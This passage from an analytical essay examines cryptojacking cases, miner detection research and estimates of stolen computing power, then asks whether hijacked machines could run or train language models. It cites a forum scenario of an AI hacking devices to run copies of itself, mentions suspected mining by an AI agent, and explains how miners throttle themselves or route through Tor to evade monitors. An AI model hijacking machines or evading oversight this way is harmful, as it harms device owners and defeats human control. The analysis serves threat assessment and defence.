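High processor use is also a poor signal on machines that are supposed to be busy, such as AI clusters.

### Electricity use at an airport

In October 2019 the security company Cyberbit reported a Monero miner at an international airport in Europe. According to Security Affairs, it was on more than half of the airport's workstations, even though they ran a standard antivirus product. Cyberbit believed the miner may have been there for months, OODA Loop reports. Power consumption had gone up, but the airport's operations weren't affected.

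Security software, rather than electricity use, exposed the miner. Cyberbit was installing a product that records what programs do on each workstation, and Trend Micro's *European International Airport Workstations Infected With Persistent Anti-CoinMiner Malware* says the product detected repeated suspicious activity during the installation. If the airport hadn't been changing its security software, the miner might have run for much longer.

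It isn't surprising that nobody acted on the power consumption. If the miner added 50 watts to each of 1,000 workstations, the increase would be 50 kilowatts, or 1% of the total at a site that uses 5 megawatts. A change in the weather could easily have a larger effect. (These figures are invented, since Cyberbit's are not public.) Electricity is a better signal where staff measure the computers' power use separately, as they did at the supercomputing centre near Munich.

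### Connections to mining pools

A miner has to exchange messages with a pool, directly or through a proxy, even if it uses little of the processor. Companies can block the addresses of known pools and raise an alarm when a machine tries to contact one.

Network traffic exposed the suspected mining by the AI agent ROME. In the case Heinemeyer described, an alert ended an infection of 300 machines after four hours. Darktrace's software monitors networks, and the miner was both mining and copying itself between machines, so either kind of traffic could have set off the alert.

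Lists of pool addresses work only if the miner contacts a listed address. perfctl reaches its pools through the anonymity network Tor, so anyone checking the victim's firewall sees a connection to Tor, not to the pool. That connection can be suspicious too, because few companies have a reason to use Tor on a web server. Aqua advises administrators to look for it.

### A miner that antivirus software had already found

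Antivirus software can detect a miner and still mislead its users. In August 2017 the security company Kaspersky first detected malware that it later named StripedFly, and its analysts classified it as an ordinary cryptocurrency miner. *StripedFly*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that the company's software raised two unexpected alarms in 2022. Code that Kaspersky had previously seen in malware from the hacking group Equation triggered them. Zero Day's *Sophisticated StripedFly Spy Platform Masqueraded for Years as Crypto Miner* links Equation to the US National Security Agency.

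When the analysts went back to the older samples, they found that the miner was one part of a much larger program that could also steal passwords, take screenshots and record from the microphone. Kaspersky found no direct evidence that Equation had made the program. *StripedFly* (2023), Kaspersky's public announcement, puts the number of victims since 2017 at more than a million.

A match with known code, not processor load, led researchers to identify the malware correctly after about five years. Securelist strongly suspects that the miner is the main reason the rest of the malware stayed hidden for so long. An analyst who found the miner had a good explanation for the malware and little reason to look further.

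### Two months before a hospital heard

In *Tennessee hospital notifies 24,000 patients after EMR system attacked with cryptocurrency mining*, the blogger Dissent (2018) quotes a notice from Decatur County General Hospital. Someone had installed a miner on the server that held the hospital's patient records. The outside company that maintained the server told the hospital about the miner on 27 November 2017.

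The miner had been on the server since at least 22 September, and the company replaced the server about four days later. The hospital heard about the miner 66 days after that September date, about two months after the server was replaced. Dissent asked why it had taken so long and got no immediate answer. The quoted notice doesn't explain how the company found the miner, so it is unclear whether a slow records system led to the discovery.

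Hospital staff had no evidence that the intruder had looked at patient data, but they couldn't rule it out, so they wrote to 24,000 patients. Finding a miner can lead to expenses like this even when the miner does little harm.

### How long the miners lasted

| Case | Time before discovery | What exposed the miner |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace's customer, 2018 | Minutes to the first alert, four hours to the end of mining | An alert to the security team |
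| Server described by JPCERT/CC, 2025 | Up to 54 hours | A user reported that someone had replaced the website |
| Tennessee hospital, 2017 | At least about four days | Not published |
| First ShadowRay campaign, 2024 | About a month of known mining | Outside researchers |
| European airport, 2019 | Possibly months | Newly installed security software |

perfctl and StripedFly aren't in the table because their three to five years describe the malware and not any one machine. Accounts of cryptojacking often confuse the two. *CryptoGuard*, for example, says that a miner called WatchDog "operated undetected for two years", but the report it cites is about a campaign that had operated for two years. The thief could have lost every machine after a week and replaced it.

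Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that eight of the fifteen campaigns that earned more than 10,000 XMR were active for about four years. They took this as a sign that antivirus companies hadn't dealt with the problem properly. It may also mean that large operators were good at finding new machines.

### What thieves give up to stay quiet

A thief can make a miner less noticeable by throttling it, so that it uses only part of the processor, or by mining only when the machine is otherwise idle. Both reduce his output:

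**Share of the machine obtained = share of capacity used × share of time spent mining**

A miner that uses 30% of the processor for 12 hours a day gets 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%, of the machine's daily computing capacity. The thief needs nearly seven such machines to match one that mines at full speed all day. This formula may slightly underestimate output for Monero, because memory often limits mining speed, so a thief who uses half the cores may lose less than half the hash rate.

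How much computing power a thief loses by hiding depends on whom he is hiding from. He loses little by hiding from an administrator who logs in occasionally. If the administrator is logged in for an hour a day, a miner that pauses for that hour loses about 4% of its time. If the server's own work also takes 13% of the processor, as on Fuentes and colleagues' server, and the miner uses only what is left, the thief still gets about 83% of the machine.

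Mining only when the machine is idle sacrifices far more mining time on a desktop computer. An office machine that someone uses for eight hours and then switches off is idle for little more than the lunch break. Some miners instead pause only when the user opens Task Manager, the Windows program that shows what is using the processor. This sacrifices almost no mining time, but it doesn't prevent the slowdown that made the user open Task Manager.

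Thieves give up the most computing power when they hide from software that monitors processor use all day, because they have to throttle the miner until it looks like an ordinary program, even when nobody is at the machine.

A throttled miner does more work in total only if it survives long enough to make up for its lower speed. A miner that runs at full speed for 10 days does 10 machine-days of work. At a quarter of the speed, it needs 40 days to do the same, and in a year it does about 91 machine-days. But a thief who can replace each machine as he loses it could run 36 machines at full speed, one after another, in that year and get about 360 machine-days. Throttling therefore makes sense for thieves who have trouble getting new machines.

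### Detecting miners from their behaviour

Researchers have built many detectors that look for mining behaviour instead of known malware files. They usually report a detection rate, the share of miners that the detector flags, and sometimes a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless machines or programs that it flags. Many combine the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

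**F1 score = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)**

The score reaches 100% only if the detector makes no mistakes.

*CryptoGuard* contains a useful test of throttling. The researchers ran 123 real malware samples on a test system of 50 virtual machines, alongside web servers and databases under heavy artificial traffic. Their own detector ignores processor load and watches system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. They compared it with an earlier detector of the same kind and with one that learns patterns of processor use:

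| Share of processor the miner used | F1 score, processor-use detector | F1 score, earlier system-call detector | F1 score, CryptoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 33% | 91% | 98% |
| 25% | 33% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| 75% | 98% | 91% | 98% |

To evade the processor-use detector, a thief would have had to throttle mining to somewhere below 50%, and 25% was low enough. He would have lost between half and three quarters of his output. CryptoGuard still detected miners throttled to 12.5%. One popular miner keeps its load low by repeatedly making a system call that hands the processor to other programs, and these calls form a pattern of their own.

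The researchers also tried a simple alarm for any program that used more than 10% of the processor. It detected one group of miners 74% of the time and the other 68%. They had to rebuild all the competing detectors from published descriptions, so the originals might do better.

A detector that rarely flags clean machines can still raise mostly false alarms when few machines are infected. CryptoGuard first looks for suspicious machines and then examines the programs on them. In the first step, its better model flagged 95% of the infected machines and 2.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, one check of 1,000 virtual machines, 10 of them infected, would flag nine or ten infected machines and about 24 clean ones.

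Examining individual programs removes many of these false alarms. The best version wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless samples, so if each of the 24 clean machines ran 50 programs, about seven programs in total would still be flagged. Before stopping a program, CryptoGuard looks for further evidence, such as a scheduled task that would restart the program. Only 40 of the 123 samples used such a task, so this check could miss real miners that left no other traces.

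The test was also easier than real use. To search for machines, the researchers trained the models on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested them on the last 90 seconds, so the training data already included the miners used in the test. All the samples dated from 2021, and 100 of the 123 belonged to one family, Sysrv. The researchers also had three samples of Kinsing, but none would run. The harmless programs were web servers and databases, so the results don't show how often CryptoGuard would flag a scientific simulation, which, like a miner, can keep a processor busy for days.

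*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects mining in encrypted network traffic, where the monitor can't read the messages. Machine learning picks out suspicious connections, and the system then actively probes them to weed out false alarms. It reached an F1 score of 99% and identified the right cryptocurrency 99.39% of the time. The probing is sensible, but it would probably be of little use against a miner like perfctl, because the visible address belongs to Tor.

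Published detection scores are hard to compare. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025) criticises a study that claimed a 98% detection rate without giving rates for false alarms or missed miners. It also describes a detector with a calculated false-alarm rate of 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion. A number like that comes from a mathematical argument about the method, and nobody could confirm it by counting mistakes on real computers.

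Tests on graphics cards are further from real conditions. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) used legitimate mining programs instead of malware, because researchers normally run malware in a virtual machine, where graphics cards perform poorly. Legitimate miners don't need to evade detection, so they are probably easier to detect. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that miners can distort performance measurements by throttling or doing unrelated work at the same time.

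Results from working networks are much scarcer. At the airport, the standard antivirus product missed a miner on more than half of the workstations, while behaviour-monitoring software found it during installation. But this is a single success, reported by the company that sells the software, and the report includes no count of false alarms.

### The miners nobody found

These cases include only miners that somebody found, so they are a poor guide to how long miners can last. Suppose thieves infect 1,000 servers on one day. Half get noisy miners that last 10 days on average before discovery, and half get quiet ones that last 1,000 days on average. Each miner's chance of being discovered stays the same from day to day. Someone who collects every discovery for the next 100 days will see nearly all 500 noisy miners but only about 50 quiet ones. The miners in that collection will have lasted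 about two weeks on average, while the true average for all 1,000 is 505 days.

The missing miners could account for much of the stolen computing power. If the quiet miners in this example run at a quarter of full speed, each does 250 machine-days of work in its lifetime, compared with 10 for a noisy one. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion of quiet miners.

Some short infections are missing too, because an administrator who finds a miner and deletes it within a day has no reason to announce it. Security companies prefer to write about large or unusual campaigns, so long infections may be overrepresented among published cases even though the longest are absent. The two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

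Botnets that were discovered late give some idea of what defenders can miss. Aqua recorded only several dozen perfctl attacks, but it believes the malware targeted millions of servers and may have infected thousands. StripedFly spread much further. Its operators kept the file for new Windows infections on a public site with a download counter, and Securelist counted 160,000 new infections between 24 February and June 2022, or roughly 1,300 to 1,600 a day. Kaspersky had first detected the malware almost five years earlier.

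perfctl's victims complained about the load for years, but people didn't realize that the complaints had a common cause. Kaspersky's software had already found StripedFly's miner, but people missed that it was hiding something else. Both cases show that malware can spread for three to five years without a proper analysis, but they don't show that a miner can run on one machine for that long without its owner noticing anything.

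StripedFly's miner regularly sent its hash rate and working time to the operators' server. Those records would show how much computing the operators got from each machine and for how long, but nobody outside the group seems to have seen them.

### Why most miners were noisy

TechTarget reports that security professionals generally consider mining malware noisy and easy to detect. This fairly describes most miners they have seen, but it doesn't show that a quiet miner is impossible, because most thieves had little reason to be careful.

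A thief who was discovered usually lost only one machine, and he might get it back, as Smominru's operators often did. On servers that several groups could break into, he also had to expect rivals to remove his miner. Kinsing kept removing 8220's miner within 13 minutes, so throttling it to avoid notice would only have reduced what 8220 earned in that time. A thief using a stolen cloud account is under similar time pressure.

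Quiet miners were easy to buy. The $13 service that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found on underground forums could mine only when the computer was idle and pause while Task Manager was open. Some sellers also guaranteed that, for a set period, they would disguise the miner again if antivirus software began to detect it. Operators who stayed quiet therefore lost more from reduced mining than they spent on the software.

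Many thieves also skipped simpler precautions. Only about 4% of the Monero campaigns disguised most of their files to make them harder to analyse, and none of the fifteen largest did. The 4% figure is probably too low for miners in general, because well-disguised files were less likely to meet Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's antivirus threshold.

perfctl's operator was more careful than most. During one of Aqua's tests he logged in to the honeypot through a hidden entrance and installed tools to examine it, apparently to find out what the researchers were doing with his malware. Yet his miner still used up the processor whenever nobody was logged in, which is how owners came to notice it. He could have throttled it to 25% as well, and on a server like Fuentes and colleagues', that would have cut his share of the machine from about 83% to 24%.

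## How much computing power the cases add up to

In mid-2018, the mining that researchers could measure on hijacked machines and in web browsers did as much work as about 125,000 laptops running full time. This is the largest total the cases support for any one moment. The table below converts each case to an equivalent number of laptops with a Core i7-8550U processor, which run at 200 H/s under CryptoNight and 1,700 H/s under RandomX. Cells are empty where there is no reliable figure.

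| Case | Date | Nominal size | Hash rate | Core i7 laptops | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru | January 2018 | 526,000 hosts | 5.6 MH/s | 28,000 | Fair: host count and wallet income, but a rough network hash rate |
| Darktrace's customer | March 2018 | 300 machines | 0.012 MH/s | 60, for four hours | Weak: assumed speed |
| Coinhive | Mid-2018 | 32 million connections a day | 5.5 MH/s | 27,500 | Strong: matched to blocks in Monero's chain |
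| Wallets checked by Unit 42 | Mid-2018 | 2,341 wallets | 19.5 MH/s | 97,500 | Strong: the pools' own readings, though some wallets may be legitimate |
| USA-138 | 2018 | 13,000 addresses | 1.25 MH/s | 6,250 | Fair: pool records, with an inferred match between two studies |
| MikroTik routers | December 2018 | 460,618 routers | | | Good count of routers, unknown number of users |
| Smominru | End of 2019 | 45,000 hosts | 0.7 MH/s | 3,500 | Weak: estimated income and an older network hash rate |
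| Kinsing | Since 2019 | | | | Counts of attacks only |
| TeamTNT | 2019 to 2022 | Over 10,000 machines | Under 0.6 MH/s | Under 350 | Fair for the known wallets, others probably missing |
| Supercomputers | 2020 | | | | No confirmed mining on a named system |
| Ukrainian suspect | From 2021 | Over 1 million virtual machines | | | Police claim |
| ShadowRay | 2023 to 2024 | Hundreds of clusters | | | Miners found, earnings unknown |
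| ShadowRay 2.0, one cluster | November 2025 | Over 1,000 machines | | | Miners found, processor speed unknown |
| Akamai's larger botnet | 2025 | | 3.3 MH/s | 1,900 | Fair: one researcher's account |

The nominal sizes are a poor guide to the work done, because matching one laptop took about 19 of Smominru's listed hosts but only two of USA-138's addresses.

Most of the rows can't be added together, because the mining took place in different years and USA-138's wallet is almost certainly among those that Unit 42 checked. Unit 42's wallets and Coinhive can be added, because researchers measured them within a few months of each other and they overlap little if at all, since Coinhive's scripts paid into accounts at Coinhive. Together they come to 25 MH/s, or 5.4% of the 462 MH/s that Rüth and colleagues found for the whole network. Not quite all of this computing power was stolen, because a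 few site owners who used Coinhive told their visitors about the mining.

The change to RandomX can make a shrinking network look as if it grew, because the same laptop computes more hashes per second under the new algorithm. FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days* (2019) reports a hash rate of 309 MH/s before the change and 952 MH/s a week later, and links the jump to the new algorithm's resistance to specialised chips. But the number of Core i7 laptops needed to match the network fell from about 1.5 million to 560,000. As in April 2018, specialised chips dropping out and miners slow to update could both explain the fall.

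### The average from 2014 to 2019

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's 4.37% is a share of all the coins mined up to April 2019, so applying it to today's network gives a wrong estimate of 313 MH/s, or 184,000 laptops. Monero issued most of its coins early, when mining one took far less work. Coin Metrics' *New additions explained* lists between 22,700 and 27,600 new XMR a day for five days in May 2014, compared with 432 a day now. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil put the thieves' average income from the campaigns they found at 13,700 XMR a month, or about 450 a day, which is more than all Monero miners together earn today.

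A better estimate treats each year separately. The 4.37% implies that about 16.9 million XMR existed in April 2019. The table divides this total among the years by assuming that daily output shrank at a constant percentage rate from May 2014 onward and was about 4,320 XMR in December 2017.

| Year | Coins issued (millions) | Assumed network average | Stolen, at 4.37% every year | Stolen, if the share rose in 2016 |
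|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, from April | 5.4 | 50 MH/s | 2.2 MH/s | 1.2 MH/s |
| 2015 | 5.1 | 50 MH/s | 2.2 MH/s | 1.2 MH/s |
| 2016 | 3.1 | 50 MH/s | 2.2 MH/s | 3.8 MH/s |
| 2017 | 1.9 | 200 MH/s | 8.7 MH/s | 15 MH/s |
| 2018 | 1.2 | 600 MH/s | 26 MH/s | 45 MH/s |
| 2019, to April | 0.2 | 800 MH/s | 35 MH/s | 60 MH/s |
| Average over time | | 235 MH/s | 10 MH/s | 17 MH/s |

The network averages are rough, especially the early ones. *Monero Hashrate* (2026), a web page of mining statistics, gives 50 to 500 MH/s for 2014 to 2017, and the table uses the bottom of that range until the end of 2016. Coinhive provided better evidence for 2017 when it said that its peak of 13.5 MH/s that September was 5% of the network, which implies a total of about 270 MH/s. The figures for 2018 and 2019 are compromises between the highs before each algorithm change and the lows after it.

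The least certain years, 2014 to 2016, affect the first estimate least. It would rise from 10 to about 13 MH/s if the network had averaged 150 MH/s in those years, and fall to 9 MH/s if the average had been close to zero.

The thieves' share probably varied from year to year. The start dates and earnings that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil published imply that campaigns begun in 2014 or 2015 mined between 194,000 and 319,000 XMR in total. Later campaigns must therefore have mined at least 420,000 XMR, all of it after the start of 2016. Monero issued about 6.4 million coins in that period, so the thieves' share was at least 6.6%. The last column of the table uses 2.4% before 2016 and 7.5% from then on. These are the midpoints of the possible ranges if the early campaigns did all their mining before 2016.

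Payments from the pools also suggest that the share rose. Coins paid out by dwarfpool and a smaller pool, poolto, were worth less than $6 each on average at the time of payment. The 429,000 XMR from crypto-pool, more than half of the total, averaged $110 each. Monero didn't reach such prices until the second half of 2017, so thieves must have mined many of these coins when the network was much bigger.

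Unit 42's reading of 19.5 MH/s shows that the last column is too high for mid-2018. The column may be more accurate for the months before April 2018, when five of the ten largest campaigns stopped. An average of 10 to 17 MH/s over the five years seems reasonable, equivalent to 50,000 to 85,000 Core i7 laptops mining continuously. That average covers only installed malware, and only the wallets that researchers found.

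### A ceiling for October 2026

Monero's total hash rate sets a limit on current theft, because all Monero mining, honest and stolen, has to fit within it.

EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) gives the total for 26 October 2026, citing the mining statistics site CoinWarz. The number of machines this represents depends on their age:

- **Recent desktop:** 7.17 GH/s ÷ 27,000 H/s = about 266,000 machines
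- **Older server:** 7.17 GH/s ÷ 4,100 H/s = about 1.75 million machines

The desktop rate comes from Kryptex's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X CPU*, a mining pool's listing for a 16-core processor. It is the maximum for that chip, so ordinary owners may get less. The other rate is the RandomX project's benchmark for the Ryzen 7 1700, an eight-core desktop chip from 2017 that stands in here for an older server. Real servers vary widely, and the many small ones that thieves hijack would be slower. The ceiling is about 574,000 machines if the desktop instead has a Ryzen 9 5950X, a chip of intermediate age that Kryptex lists at 12,500 H/s.

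The ceiling also changes during the year. CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* shows a record of 7.54 GH/s on 16 January 2026 and 6.52 GH/s on 18 May, and Kryptex's *XMR mining pool* shows 4.91 GH/s on 25 July. That range is equivalent to 182,000 to 279,000 recent desktops. *Monero Hashrate* gives a much lower figure for early 2026, about 2.5 GH/s. CoinWarz is more credible because it publishes the mining difficulty behind its May figure, and 782 billion hashes every 120 seconds comes to 6.52 GH/s.

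Much of this hash rate doesn't come from botnets. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* attributes nearly a quarter of the blocks to one openly operated pool. If botnets now had 5% of the network, the top of the range asserted in *Lattice*, they would be running at 359 MH/s, equivalent to 13,000 recent desktops, 87,000 of the older eight-core machines or 211,000 Core i7 laptops. The 5% is unsupported, but the laptop figure is of the same order of magnitude as the 125,000 laptops of mid-2018.

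The ceiling limits computing power, not the number of infected machines. If each miner got only 15% of its machine's computing power, it would take about 1.8 million machines to do the work of 266,000 desktops mining full time. The ceiling also doesn't apply to thieves who mine other currencies or to hijacked machines that aren't mining.

### From hashes to floating-point operations

AI developers usually measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A hash rate can't be converted directly into FLOP per second (FLOP/s), because arithmetic speed doesn't limit Monero mining.

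CryptoNight needs 2 MB of fast memory for each attempt, which takes up far more of a chip than the circuitry for Bitcoin's hash function, according to *The Risks of WebGL* (2019). *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking research, explains that this memory is part of the L3 cache on an ordinary processor. A processor with 8 MB of L3 cache therefore has room for only four attempts at a time, however many arithmetic units it has. Most of CryptoNight's steps are encryption and whole-number arithmetic, so a count of its floating-point operations would be close to zero. RandomX does include floating-point arithmetic, but mixes it with whole-number operations and continual reads from memory.

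In the RandomX project's benchmarks, the Core i9-9900K is about 16 times as fast as the Core i3-3220 under CryptoNight, but only 11 times as fast under RandomX. At most one of those figures can match the ratio of the two chips' floating-point speeds, and probably neither does.

It is safer to convert the hash rate into machines and then ask how much arithmetic those machines could do at their theoretical peak. Kryptex lists the Ryzen 9 9950X with 16 cores and a base speed of 4.3 billion cycles a second. Assume that each core can complete between 32 and 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers:

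- 16 cores × 4.3 billion cycles × 32 to 64 operations = 2.2 to 4.4 trillion FLOP/s
- 266,000 desktops × 2.2 to 4.4 trillion = 0.6 to 1.2 quintillion FLOP/s

That is the peak for the whole Monero network. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of machine. At three billion cycles a second and 16 operations per cycle, 1.75 million of the older eight-core chips would reach about 0.67 quintillion FLOP/s, which is in the same range. For the Core i7 laptop, 0.2 to 0.5 trillion FLOP/s is a reasonable assumption.

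### One accelerator and one data centre

Nvidia's B200, an accelerator in wide use in 2026, is rated at about 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. The table compares it with the stolen machines, in quadrillions of FLOP/s.

| Mining | Full-time machines | Theoretical peak | Equivalent B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru, January 2018 | 28,000 laptops | 6 to 14 | 2.5 to 6 |
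| Unit 42's wallets and Coinhive, mid-2018 | 125,000 laptops | 25 to 63 | 11 to 28 |
| 5% of Monero mining, October 2026 | 13,000 desktops | 29 to 58 | 13 to 26 |
| All Monero mining, October 2026 | 266,000 desktops | 585 to 1,170 | 260 to 520 |

Smominru's half a million hosts could therefore do, at best, about as much arithmetic as six accelerators, fewer than the eight that commonly share one AI server. The comparison slightly understates what the processors can do, because some recent ones handle 16-bit numbers twice as fast as 32-bit ones. It also overstates the botnet's usable power, because it assumes that machines scattered across the internet could all work at their peak on the same job.

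The largest AI data centres in 2026 draw about a gigawatt. If each B200 needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site of that size can run 500,000. Their combined peak would be about 1.1 sextillion FLOP/s, roughly a thousand to two thousand times that of all Monero mining.

The difference in electricity use is much smaller. Kryptex lists the Ryzen 9 9950X at 170 watts, so 266,000 of them would draw about 45 megawatts, or 1/22 of the data centre's power. Most of the gap in arithmetic exists because accelerators do much more arithmetic per watt.

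Monero mining depends on memory, so memory speed is also a useful comparison. A B200 can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and a recent desktop about 90 billion. By that measure, all Monero mining would match about 3,000 B200s. That is several times as many as the comparison by arithmetic speed suggests, but still only 0.6% of the data centre.

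## Whether other heavy workloads could run on such machines

Smominru mined on about half a million machines, but mining needs little from a machine except processor time, so this doesn't show that an AI system could run on as many. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post about how an AI might gain power, describes an AI that hacks consumer devices and servers and uses them to run copies of itself. Most of Smominru's hosts could probably have guessed passwords, few could have run a mid-sized language model, and hardly any could have helped to train one.

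The table compares mining with three other jobs. Guessing passwords means trying candidates against a stolen list of hashed passwords until one matches. Running a language model means getting answers from a finished model. Training one means setting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

| | Mining Monero | Guessing passwords | Running a model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
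| Independent pieces of work | Every hash | Every guess | Separate requests, but not the words within an answer | Few, because machines must keep combining results |
| Memory per machine | About 2 GB | Usually little | The whole model or a share of it | Several times as much as running it |
| Traffic between machines | Almost none | Almost none | None if the model fits on one machine, otherwise constant | Heavy |
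| If a machine vanishes | Its future attempts are lost | Another machine must repeat its guesses | Its answers are lost | Its recent work is lost, and others may have to wait |
| Checking a result | One hash | Easy for a match, hard for "no match" | Often means repeating the work | Hard |
| Secrets on the machine | A wallet or proxy address | The stolen hashes | Questions, answers and perhaps the model | The model and its training data |

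### Independent work on volunteers' computers

Password guessing is the most like mining of the three, but the thief has to keep track of which guesses have been tried. If a machine disappears, another has to search its range, which may contain the one right password, whereas a lost miner's work doesn't need to be repeated.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, shows how much computing can be done in independent pieces. During the pandemic in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) conservatively estimates its peak at 1.01 quintillion FLOP/s. That is roughly 70 to 170 times the theoretical peak of the laptops that matched Smominru in January 2018.

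Press reports gave higher figures. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, reported 1.5 exaFLOP/s, and a few weeks later TechSpot reported 2.4 exaFLOP/s in *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Shilov's figure included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, while Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over three days and assumed that each was slower than a card from before 2015. A long counting window inflates the size of a volunteer project, as it does for a botnet.

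Graphics cards did most of the computing. At the peak, about 280,000 cards and 4.8 million processor cores were running simulations. NVIDIA (2020) quotes the project's statement that cards were 20 to 30 times as fast as processors for certain calculations. If each processor had four cores, 1.2 million processors were taking part, and the cards did as much work as another 5.6 to 8.4 million. The cards would then have supplied more than 80% of the project's computing power.

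Some of the simulations depended on earlier ones. For some proteins, the researchers ran a batch and used the most promising results as starting points for the next. This worked because each piece kept a machine busy for tens of minutes to a few days, and the machine contacted the project only at the beginning and end. A botnet could handle a job like this too. But Folding@home's volunteers had installed the software themselves, so nobody was trying to remove it, and no rival was competing for their processors.

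### A 27-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters, so the machine needs enough memory to hold them and fast access to that memory.

*Capacity over TFLOPS* (Yune, Majeed and Balan, 2026) tested a model with 27 billion parameters on two six-core computers. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model is about 54 GB. The test used a version compressed to roughly four bits per parameter, a 16.65 GB file that needs some extra memory while running.

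| | Desktop, 2022 processor | Mobile workstation, 2018 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory installed | 67 GB | 34 GB |
| Memory used by the model | 25.0 GB | 20.4 GB |
| Wait for the first token | 18 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Speed | 2.36 tokens/s | 0.62 tokens/s |
| Speed with a 2-billion-parameter model | 19.4 tokens/s | 2.36 tokens/s |

At these speeds, the model would take about 2.4 hours to write 20,000 tokens on the desktop and 9 hours on the workstation. Yune and colleagues describe this as suitable for overnight work but not for conversation.

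The processors could do the arithmetic much faster, but they spend most of their time waiting for memory. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a modern processor performs about a trillion operations a second but reads only about 50 GB a second from memory, so it needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy. At four bits per parameter, each byte holds two parameters, and each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. That is four operations per byte, a fifth of what the processor could do.

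*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple rule for the maximum speed of one answer:

**Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model**

For a 16.65 GB model and 50 GB a second, the maximum is 3 tokens per second, which fits the desktop's 2.36.

Modern servers read memory faster. *FairyFuse* (2026) reports that an Intel Xeon 8558P ran a 4.1 GB model at 26.2 tokens per second, which means it read about 107 GB a second. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) reports up to 258 GB a second on Graviton4, a processor Amazon uses in its cloud. At those rates, the 27-billion-parameter model would run at about 6 to 15 tokens per second, which is fast enough for conversation. However, these are large, recent server processors, and a thief on a small virtual machine would get only part of one.

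### What Smominru's hosts could have run

Most of Smominru's hosts had only one to four cores and ran old versions of Windows, but Harpaz doesn't say how much memory they had. The old Core i3 in the RandomX project's benchmarks had 4 GB, which is plausible for a small machine of that age, and the 32-bit version of Windows 7 can't use more. The 27-billion-parameter model needs five or six times that much memory.

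Mining needed much less memory, only a few megabytes in the case of CryptoNight. RandomX needs 2 GB, which excludes many of the small connected devices that make up large botnets, according to its documentation, *RandomX*. The algorithm also has a slower mode that needs only 256 MB, intended for checking other miners' results. A Raspberry Pi with 1 GB of memory could run only that mode, and reached 20 H/s. A mid-sized language model needs ten times as much memory as RandomX's 2 GB, so it would exclude more hijacked machines.

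Old memory is also slow. The i3 could read at most about 21 GB a second from memory, so even with enough memory it couldn't have run the model faster than about 1.3 tokens per second.

Just over 200 of the 90,000 Smominru machines in Harpaz's records had more than eight cores. If those were the only ones with enough memory, and their share was the same in January 2018, about 1,200 of the botnet's 526,000 hosts could have run the model. They would have produced 1,200 to 2,400 tokens per second in total, at one or two each. By the bandwidth rule, a B200 accelerator can produce about 480 tokens per second for one answer, so three to five would have matched all 1,200 hosts. A B200 can also work on many answers each time it reads the model, which would make its total output much higher. The number of cores is an imperfect guide to memory, though, and some database servers with few cores probably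 had plenty of it.

Many of the other hosts could have run a model with 2 billion parameters, which takes up less than 2 GB at four bits per parameter. Such a model is far less capable, and running a hundred thousand copies would improve its answers only on tasks where trying many times helps.

Some newer models use only a few of their parameters for each token, which speeds them up but doesn't save memory. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) tested one that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time. The processor therefore reads only about a ninth of the model for each token, but the machine still has to hold all 28.64 GB in memory.

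For running the largest models, one strong machine is more useful than any number of weak ones working separately. A 4 GB host can't run even a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a server with two processors and one or two consumer graphics cards that ran such a version at 28 tokens per second.

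### Splitting a model between machines

Several small machines can run one model together if each holds some of the model's layers. To produce a token, the first machine runs its layers and passes the result to the second, and so on. Each token depends on the one before it, so work on the next token can't start until the last machine has finished.

Suppose ten hosts with the i3's memory speed each held a tenth of the 27-billion-parameter model. Reading the parameters would take about 0.8 seconds per token in total. If passing results from one host to the next over the internet took 50 milliseconds, the ten handovers would add half a second per token, and one answer would arrive at about 0.8 tokens per second. The group could produce more in total by working on several answers at once, but each answer would still be slow. In a data centre, the delay between machines would be negligible.

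The bigger problem is that all ten hosts have to keep working. If hosts stayed in Smominru's botnet for about ten days on average, as the figures from 2019 suggest, a group of ten would lose one about once a day. The group would then stop producing answers until another host had loaded the missing part. Owners who switched their machines off overnight would cause more interruptions.

The hosts also need to receive the model. A complete copy is 16.65 GB, while a mining program is usually a few megabytes. Smominru infected 4,700 machines a day in August 2019, and sending each of them a complete copy would have taken 78 terabytes of traffic a day.

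### Training across distant sites

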